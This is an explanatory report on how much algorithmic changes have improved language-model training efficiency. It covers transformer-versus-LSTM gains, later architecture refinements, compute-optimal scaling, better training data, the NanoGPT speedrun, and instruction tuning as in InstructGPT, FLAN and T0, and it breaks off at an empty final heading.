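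The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the f(C) formula, a larger exponent means a gain that grows with scale. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the modern transformer's compute based on the fitted curves, or 5.9 times based on the training runs themselves. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. Models at these losses are weak, giving the right token a probability of about 0.5% and 1.2% respectively.

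Extending the curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold from switching from LSTMs to an early-style transformer. At the 2023 level, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain is 352-fold. The 2023 figure assumes developers split their compute between model size and data as OpenAI recommended in 2020, which later work found inefficient. Correcting the split would multiply the gain by another 3.7.

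The calculation of 352 also appears to start from the transformer's compute. With the published constants, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match an early-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Dividing by 3.7 gives roughly 380, close to the reported 352. The definition of f(C) instead starts from an LSTM with the same budget, for which the constants give only about 230 before dividing by 3.7.

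### Other estimates of the gain

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use the results of Vaswani and colleagues to estimate that the transformer reduced training compute by a factor of 20 to 50. They divide the training compute of the English–German ConvS2S ensemble by that of the base transformer, which gives 23, and that of the English–French ensemble by that of the big transformer, which gives 52. The English–German results support the first comparison, but the paper describes it as English to French, where the base transformer did worse than the systems it supposedly matched.

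A more serious weakness is the use of ensembles as the baseline. Ensembles take a lot of compute to gain a point of BLEU, so comparing against them makes the transformer's gain look larger. The base transformer used about a sixth of the compute of the best earlier single model for German, and the big one used about a fifth for French. Both transformers also scored higher, so these figures imply efficiency gains of at least 6 and 5 times but don't set an upper limit.

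Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent, evaluated on standard text collections. In their model, using a transformer lowers the removable loss by a fixed proportion, estimated at 4.6%. Achieving the same reduction without a transformer would take 7.2 times as much compute (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7).

Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the transformer, which does not match this estimate. The number most likely comes from a passage in which Ho and colleagues quote Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that a transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation model, with 61 times less compute. That comparison covers three years of progress, including the invention of attention for translation. Against GNMT, which was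 only a year older than the transformer, Hernandez and Brown found a 9-fold gain.

Epoch AI, several of whose researchers wrote the paper with Ho, summarizes the transformer's contribution as "almost two years of algorithmic progress". That fits a 7.2-fold gain, which would take 1.9 years at the paper's rate of progress (a factor of 2.83 a year), but not a 60-fold gain, which would take nearly four.

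The table converts the estimates into the years that compute growth alone would need, at 4.1-fold a year.

| Estimate | Gain | Years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured in small models | 7.9 to 29 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2017 compute | 77 | 3.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 352 | 4.2 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 | 2.1 to 2.8 |
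| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.7) |
| Hernandez and Brown, against a 2014 translator | 61 | 2.9 |

Ho and colleagues' model gives transformers the same scaling exponents as other networks, so the gain it estimates is almost constant by construction, at 6.6 for 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 for 10^25. Their low figure therefore does not rule out a gain that grows with scale. They also tried models whose exponents could change over time, and these fitted the data nearly as well as the one they chose. Published results of this kind are too noisy to show whether the gain grows with scale.

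### Problems with the extrapolation

At six FLOP per parameter per token, training the largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2017 estimate extrapolates to roughly ten times that compute, and the 2023 estimate to about 65,000 times. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but it reflects only how well the line fits the data, not whether the same line holds at larger scales.

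Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction and recalculating their total for all algorithmic gains by 2023, originally 3,360. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With the fitted coefficient held fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to over two million, though this variant also changes the losses they had measured. The 352 is therefore at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. Their choice of 1.9 for the irreducible loss made much less difference.

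The LSTMs may also have had room to improve. Gundlach and colleagues followed a strong recipe from 2017, gave the LSTMs the same kind of learning-rate search as the transformers, and turned off dropout after finding that this lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They used a single layer because two layers did worse at every size they tested, but this might not hold in models thousands of times larger. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, while people have spent years looking for the best transformer settings. They acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might shrink the gap or change the exponent.

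The training setup could bias the comparison in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. Short passages should therefore favor the LSTM. But the LSTM's training carried error signals back only within stretches of 32 tokens, which limited what it could learn about longer connections.

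Earlier research on exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little change in exponents across network designs or training methods. They also cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs in speech recognition. An exponent gap between LSTMs and transformers on text is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. A gain of roughly 5 to 30 at the scales researchers have tested directly is much better supported.

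The transformer can run more of its operations at the same time, so it can finish training far sooner than another network that performs the same number of operations. This speed may have mattered more in practice than the savings in FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, so their gains exclude it. Vaswani and colleagues instead multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU. With their method, a network that left its GPUs half idle would appear to use twice the FLOP it performed, so Sanderson and colleagues' figure of 20 to 50 probably includes some of the transformer's speed advantage.

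Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that their estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute, since part of the apparent gain from scale would then be due to the design. No compute-equivalent gain can capture that effect, because the definition assumes that the old method's larger run is possible. An LSTM with 352 times the compute of a 2023 transformer may match it on a fitted curve, but nobody could have trained one in a reasonable time.

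### Recurrent networks after the transformer

Evidence from the past few years suggests that later recurrent designs, unlike earlier ones, do not fall behind as compute grows, so attention may not be the only way to get these gains. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, carries a running summary through the text like an LSTM, but its updates have a mathematical form that lets a GPU process a whole passage in parallel during training. xLSTM, which a team including Hochreiter introduced in 2024, revises the LSTM itself with new gates and a larger memory, part of which also trains in parallel.

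*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares xLSTMs and transformers of various sizes and reports that xLSTMs reach a lower training loss for the same compute. As expected, the advantage grows with the length of the text, since the compute needed for full attention grows with the square of the length, while xLSTM's grows in proportion to it. The best xLSTM for a given amount of compute has more parameters than the best transformer, but xLSTMs produce text faster than transformers of the same size. If the result holds at the scale of today's largest models, recurrence itself was not what kept earlier recurrent networks from matching transformers.

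Frontier developers still use attention, but some now use less of it. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models, released in 2025, replace most attention layers with Mamba layers. Kimi Linear, released the same year by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has three recurrent layers, which need less computation, for every layer of full attention. Both designs keep some attention layers, which suggests that looking up exact earlier words is still worth the extra computation.

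Gundlach and colleagues excluded xLSTM because they wanted a baseline that researchers could have used before 2017. Their exponent gap is therefore between transformers and the LSTMs of that period, not recurrent networks in general. If nobody had thought of the transformer in 2017, the field might have reached similar efficiency by improving recurrent networks, perhaps several years later. The delay is hard to estimate because the people who designed Mamba and xLSTM could learn from the transformer and compare their models with it.

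## Later improvements to pretraining

Since 2017, researchers have made many changes to the transformer, its training methods and its training text. Most of these changes are little known outside the field. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who estimates that every frontier company regularly finds improvements equivalent to using about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes about 2 times, and "every once in a while" about 10 times.

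### Removing one component at a time

An ablation experiment removes one part of a working system to see how much worse the system does without it. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative and retuning the learning rate each time. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. The last column below gives each gain as months of compute growth at 4.1-fold a year.

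| Component | Alternative | Gain | Months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 | Under 0.5 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU, an older function | 1.17 | 1.3 |
| Rotary position encoding | The 2017 position pattern | 1.44 | 3.1 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Gradient descent with one step size | 1.67 | 4.4 |
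| Normalizing numbers before each layer's calculation | Normalizing them afterwards | 1.87 | 5.3 |

No component helped as much as doubling the compute. AdamW performed about the same as Adam, the optimizer that the original transformer used in 2017, so it does not count as progress since then.

The gains also shrink when they are combined. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once (the schedule, the function inside each layer, the position encoding and the normalization) to approximate a 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute. The reduction was 1.33 times according to the fitted curves and 2.7 times in a direct comparison of training runs. On these figures, about six years of architectural refinements were worth between two and eight months of compute growth.

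Multiplying the separate gains from an LSTM to a modern transformer gives a predicted gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Dividing out the later refinements leaves about 6 for the transformer itself in both cases, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the refinements. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to cars. A Model T engine in a modern car may run worse than it did in the Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Judging the modern engine by that test would overrate it, and adding up such tests for every part would overrate progress in cars.

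Scale could change these numbers a little. The modern transformer's exponent was slightly higher than the older version's, a difference that Gundlach and colleagues treat as negligible. If the difference is real, the refinements' gain would roughly double from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP. Some refinements also mainly keep training stable, a practical benefit that FLOP counts don't capture. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain gradient descent on more than 128 passages at a time.

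### Dividing compute between model size and data

A correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data improved pretraining more than any of these components. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the size of the model must halve the amount of training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any additional compute into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule that researchers call Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it.

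Gundlach and colleagues worked out what the earlier advice cost, using a formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted to its own runs:

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss from the model being too small, the second is the loss from too little data, and 1.69 is the loss that no amount of training removes. The 2020 advice amounts to N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27, where C is training compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models in 2023, the two recipes give the following:

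| Recipe | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 advice | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.094 | 0.433 | 0.526 |
| 2022 correction | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.431 |

The older recipe trains a large model on too few tokens for its size. The corrected recipe would reach the same loss of 0.526 with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 3.7 times less compute, a saving equal to about eleven months of compute growth. Avoiding an extreme ratio of tokens to parameters matters much more than finding the exact best one. The formula recommends about 64 tokens per parameter here, while the usual rule of thumb is 20. A model trained at 20 would still have a removable loss of 0.438, almost as low as at the recommended ratio.

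The old advice did little harm at smaller scales. By the same calculation, correcting it gains nothing at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traces the error to the small runs Kaplan and colleagues used and to details of their setup, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) adds that exposing the mistake took a series of very large and expensive runs, and suggests that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter.

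These figures assume that developers followed the 2020 formula, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this is true for many models. GPT-3 clearly departed from the formula, which recommends about 500 billion parameters for its compute, because it had only 175 billion. At that size, the correction would have been worth a factor of about 3, not the 11 implied by the formula. The 3.7 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of the historical gain.

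### Changes that pay off only in large models

Sanderson and colleagues sort algorithmic changes by this kind of dependence on scale. They call a change compute-independent if it helps small models about as much as large ones, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or does some harm, until models become large.

Their compute-independent group contains layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle set by the word's position, so the match between two words depends on how far apart they are. FlashAttention computes attention in blocks that suit a GPU's memory, which saves time without reducing the number of operations.

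The compute-dependent group includes the transformer, sparse attention, multi-query attention and mixture of experts. In sparse attention, each word draws on only some of the earlier words. In multi-query attention, all the attention heads share one set of keys and values. Google's Noam Shazeer introduced it in 2019 and found that it made generating text about twelve times faster, with almost no change in training speed or translation quality. It helps mostly when running a model, and the benefit grows with model size and text length.

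Sanderson and colleagues then tested six variants on nanoGPT, a compact public program for training models like GPT-2. They used models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters and ran each variant for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full training run. They measured the gain as the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the changed model needed to reach the same loss.

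| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalization and rotary encoding together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse and multi-query attention hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, as the classification predicts. It fits less well that the combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by about half when the model only doubled in size. Since the runs stopped so early, the changes may mainly speed up the start of training, but two model sizes are too few to tell.

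The published figures also contain an inconsistency. In the larger model, sparse attention and multi-query attention both finished with a lower loss than the plain model, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1. This doesn't change the direction of the trend, but the exact values aren't very reliable.

Unlike in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the separate gains that Sanderson and colleagues measured nearly multiply. Multiplying them gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, close to the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues added improvements to a plain model, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a finished one. Only removing improvements can exaggerate a gain by leaving the remaining parts mismatched.

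Mixture of experts, which neither team tested, may be the largest later change to the architecture. It replaces part of each layer with many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. The idea dates from 1991, but using it in large language models required ways to divide the work evenly among the experts and spread them over many chips.

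Estimates of its gain differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues take a factor of 2 from earlier studies, while Sanderson and colleagues give 7 to 11. Their upper figure comes from comparing the training hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which also differed in chips, data and other design choices. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later scaling laws, one of which implies a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20 at 10^20. In both laws the gain grows with compute, so the second would put it above 20 at 10^22 FLOP. They can't both be right about its size, but both imply that a constant factor of 2 is too low.

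Josephson, a co-author of the nanoGPT study, concludes that people with small computers will struggle to find gains that appear only at scale. He reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are fewer runs at true frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. Small tests can also overstate gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

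### Better training data

Experiments on model design usually hold the training text fixed, so they leave out improvements to the data, which may be the largest source of ordinary gains. Loss depends on the text used to measure it. A model trained on encyclopedias will predict encyclopedias well and forum posts badly, so comparing collections of training text requires some other measure.

In September 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han that used benchmark scores instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered from a far larger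 scrape of the web. Patel and Han trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and dataset, with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data were worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, or about 1.51-fold a year, and six years of better model recipes were worth 3.7-fold, or about 1.24-fold a year. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But if the compute gains multiplied, together they would be worth about 44-fold, while the joint improvement they report, 1.57-fold a year, comes to about 15-fold over six years, so these improvements overlap too.

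Some results were noisy. The Pile, a varied collection including scientific papers, patents and code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests measure knowledge of ordinary English web pages. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget even though its loss on held-out text was lower.

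Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model research mattered little. In their view, its main contribution was to make larger runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming extremely slow. No experiment at 10^19 FLOP can detect that benefit. They add that small models gain more from clean data because they have little room to store anything useless, while a large model can train on mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Forethought cites a study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If that holds generally, data filtering, unlike the transformer, helps most in small experiments.

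Other improvements to data may last longer. Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, with the best argument that most supposedly algorithmic progress comes from data. Developers have moved from barely sorted web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They pay specialist companies large sums for this data. One of them, Surge AI, had revenue of more than a billion dollars by August 2025.

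Gains can be large when a bigger model already exists to produce the training material. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, and a copy does not advance the frontier. Epoch AI thinks that data explains much of the progress but is not convinced that the numbers support this, partly because some studies that tried to exclude such copies still found very fast improvement.

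### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, gives a more detailed record of progress than Patel and Han's comparison of recipes a year apart. Contributors try to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text as quickly as they can, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything else. By April 2026 they had set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

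METR (2026), a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorted the records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Some were trivial, such as upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the standard software for this work, which Byrnes says gave a 9% speed-up. Others borrowed ideas from elsewhere, including FlashAttention. Many ideas originated in the contest itself, including Muon, an optimizer that evens out each update to a table of parameters so that a few directions do not dominate it. Muon has since been used to train much larger models.

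Later records use more specialized changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the "smear module", which replaces attention heads that attend only to the previous token with an operation that requires less compute.

The total speed-up is about 33-fold, or roughly 4% per record on average, but gains per record have shrunk. The 64 records since January 2025 cut training time by 57% in total, averaging a little over 1% each, and none contributed more than 8%. Most of the early records imported or adapted existing techniques, and contributors invented more of the later techniques themselves.

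In July 2026 METR estimated what these gains cost. It interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together improved speed by 9.8%. It also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussion. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The earliest records had cost only about $200 per 1%, because other people had already done the research. The later cost stayed roughly constant even as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

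METR calls these estimates highly uncertain. The AI model's figures matched the contributors' own only weakly, and METR scaled them up to fit. The hours exclude work on the research papers that some records drew on, and one contributor mentioned about 500 further hours of thinking and talking over a year. At the quoted rate, another doubling of speed would take around 1,100 hours. That is little work by the standards of AI companies, but the rate applies to one very small model on one type of machine, and it measures training time rather than FLOP.

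### How much has changed since the transformer

Byrnes used much of this evidence to estimate the total improvement. He counts only changes to the learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He estimates that these changes brought probably less than a tenfold improvement from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year. He allows two- or threefold for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps twofold for everything they did not test. He leaves out better data, methods for handling long texts, and adjustments to particular hardware. He thinks the gains from hardware adjustments are limited because a chip cannot be more than fully used. He wrote the post quickly, says he is not an expert, and hopes to use the history of language models in an argument about how suddenly a future kind of AI might improve.

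Byrnes also checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from hardware-specific adjustments and 8-fold from data. He chose these factors to match the total, so they show only that his account can fit it.

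His first version estimated a gain of only three- to fivefold, and he raised the estimate after readers objected. One commenter argued that the field has produced more than 40 innovations and that Gundlach and colleagues tested six. The commenter listed many published by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and estimated that Muon alone gives about a twofold gain. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023, which excludes later advances such as Muon.

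The same commenter pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and suggested that unpublished algorithms might matter a great deal. Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on about twenty times as many books, so data could explain the difference. Nobody outside DeepMind can tell how much each factor contributed.

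Another reader thought that experiments as small as those of Gundlach and colleagues could easily miss gains that appear at scale, and Byrnes agreed that their accounting probably contains some inaccuracies. His estimate is most open to challenge on mixture of experts, which alone could account for most of his tenfold allowance, or exceed it, if Forethought's figures are right. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain from model recipes is well below ten, but none of those recipes was tested above 10^19 FLOP.

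## Instruction tuning and human feedback

Lowering a model's pretraining loss makes it better at predicting text, but doesn't make it do what a user asks. Instruction tuning teaches it to do so by training it further on requests paired with good responses. In 2022 OpenAI used less than 2% of GPT-3's training compute for instruction tuning, and people then preferred the responses of a tuned model to those of an untuned one with more than a hundred times as many parameters. The smaller model still did much worse on tests of reading and translation. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain was new ability and how much was elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has.

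### Why a base model does not answer

A base model continues text, and in its training text, instructions are not always followed by a response. "Write a short story about a frog" may come from a school worksheet, where the next line is another exercise. A question may come from an exam paper, where the next lines are four possible answers.

GPT-3 often continued requests in this way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a short piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and did not pick one. It did answer the question about the code in roughly half of its attempts, so it could often do the task, but the prompt did not make an answer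 much more likely than more exam text.

Users could work around this with few-shot prompting, which puts several solved examples before the request so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation. The method needs no training, but someone has to write good examples, and small models benefit much less from them than large ones.

### The InstructGPT procedure

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted GPT-3 to respond to requests without such help. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The team used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

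The contractors began by writing good responses to about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, because few people were sending plain instructions to GPT-3 at the time. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations with ordinary next-word prediction for 16 passes through the set. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but the researchers continued because people preferred the responses of the longer-trained model.

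Next came the rankings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, a contractor ranked between four and nine model responses from best to worst. Ranking four responses yields six pairs to compare, and ranking nine yields 36. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that gives a response a single score instead of predicting the next word. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a less preferred response y_l, the loss is

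loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all pairs. Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability that a person prefers the first response.

Suppose the cookery company asks its model how to thicken a sauce, and a contractor prefers response A to response B. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A, and the loss is 0.31. If it scored A 3 points above B, the loss would be 0.05. If it scored B 1 point above A, the loss would be 1.31.

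OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were in the training data, and 69.6% of the choices made by other contractors. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor would have.

In the last step, the model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, for which the researchers needed no human answers or rankings. The reward model scored each response, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. The learning method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. For each response y, the training tried to maximize

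r(x, y) − β · log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

where π_RL is the probability that the model in training gives the response and π_SFT is the probability that the model trained only on demonstrations gives it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. Without it, training could settle on strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so a response that had become a thousand times more likely lost about 0.14 points.

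Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models worse at several standard tests. To reduce this effect, the researchers added a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, and mixed in eight passages of such text for every response the model wrote. The name InstructGPT usually refers to the models trained this way.

These steps took little compute. OpenAI reported that training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (each 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together they used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.8% of GPT-3's training compute, excluding trial runs and the contractors' work. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it increases by 1.8% in under a week.

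### What people preferred

For the main test, contractors judged responses to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Each model's score was the share of cases in which they preferred its response to that of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison is indirect because it relies on a third model, and Ouyang and colleagues show the margin only in a chart.

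Ouyang and colleagues do compare models of equal size. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71% (±4 points). To find that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting and submitted their two best attempts, and the team kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This modest effort reduced InstructGPT's advantage from odds of almost six to one to about two and a half to one. The researchers also report that contractors still preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3 when GPT-3 had the prompt.

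The test favored InstructGPT in some ways. Many of the judges had helped to produce its training data, so the researchers also hired contractors who had not, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, who naturally wrote instructions, so the researchers also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly. Both checks still used only prompts from OpenAI's own customers and judges from the companies that supplied its contractors.

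The mix of requests also affects the preference score. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts customers sent, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. If a customer wants an advertisement for toys, an ordinary one from a small model is more useful than a fluent but off-topic page from a large model. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a model attempts the task at all.

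### Where the small model stayed behind

Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on standard tests with known answers. The table gives some of the results for prompts without solved examples. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and in the Winograd test it identifies which noun a pronoun refers to. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires counting or arithmetic. All scores run from 0 to 100.

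| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| Winograd | 56.7 | 69.2 | 74.0 | 73.1 |
| SQuAD | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| News summaries | 18.2 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 22.0 |

The small InstructGPT did better than the large GPT-3 only on news summaries. Using 130 times the pretraining compute raised the HellaSwag score by 23 points, while tuning the small model raised it by 0.3. On SQuAD, DROP and translation, tuning lowered the scores of both the small and large models, even with pretraining text mixed in.

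Part of the loss seems to come from how the tuned models respond rather than what they can do. Without solved examples, the largest model's DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.2 after tuning. With them, it fell only from 35.3 to 33.3, and the model's SQuAD score was almost the same as GPT-3's.

The evidence on truthfulness is also mixed for the small model. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their preprint that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers to these questions about twice as often as GPT-3, but changed this to "more often" in the NeurIPS conference version. When people rated the answers, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

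### Tuning on many tasks: FLAN and T0

While OpenAI was collecting instructions and rankings, other groups tried tuning models on existing academic datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on more than 60 datasets, rewriting each task as a plain-language instruction. They tested the result, FLAN, on types of task left out of its training. When neither model was given solved examples, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On six, FLAN without solved examples beat GPT-3 with them by a large margin.

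FLAN's gains depended on the size of the base model. Wei and colleagues found that tuning lowered the smaller versions' scores on unseen tasks. The gains also depended on the number of datasets and on phrasing the tasks as natural instructions.

Instruction tuning can also help smaller models, as it did for *T0* the same year, which has about 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0 matched or beat every GPT-3 model on 9 of 11 datasets held out of its training. Some of these datasets tested natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Neither T0 nor GPT-3 had trained on that task, and T0's base model did not beat GPT-3 on it before tuning. The two models also differ in design and training text, so the comparison does not give a clean compute-equivalent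 gain. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025), a study of small and multilingual models, cites research in which instruction tuning helped smaller models substantially. The harm that Wei and colleagues saw may therefore reflect their particular models and data.

A model tuned to do well on academic tasks was not necessarily one that people liked to use. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's datasets and another on about a million from T0's. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. Both versions did only about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, probably because academic datasets contain so little of the open-ended writing that customers want.

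### The compute-equivalent gain

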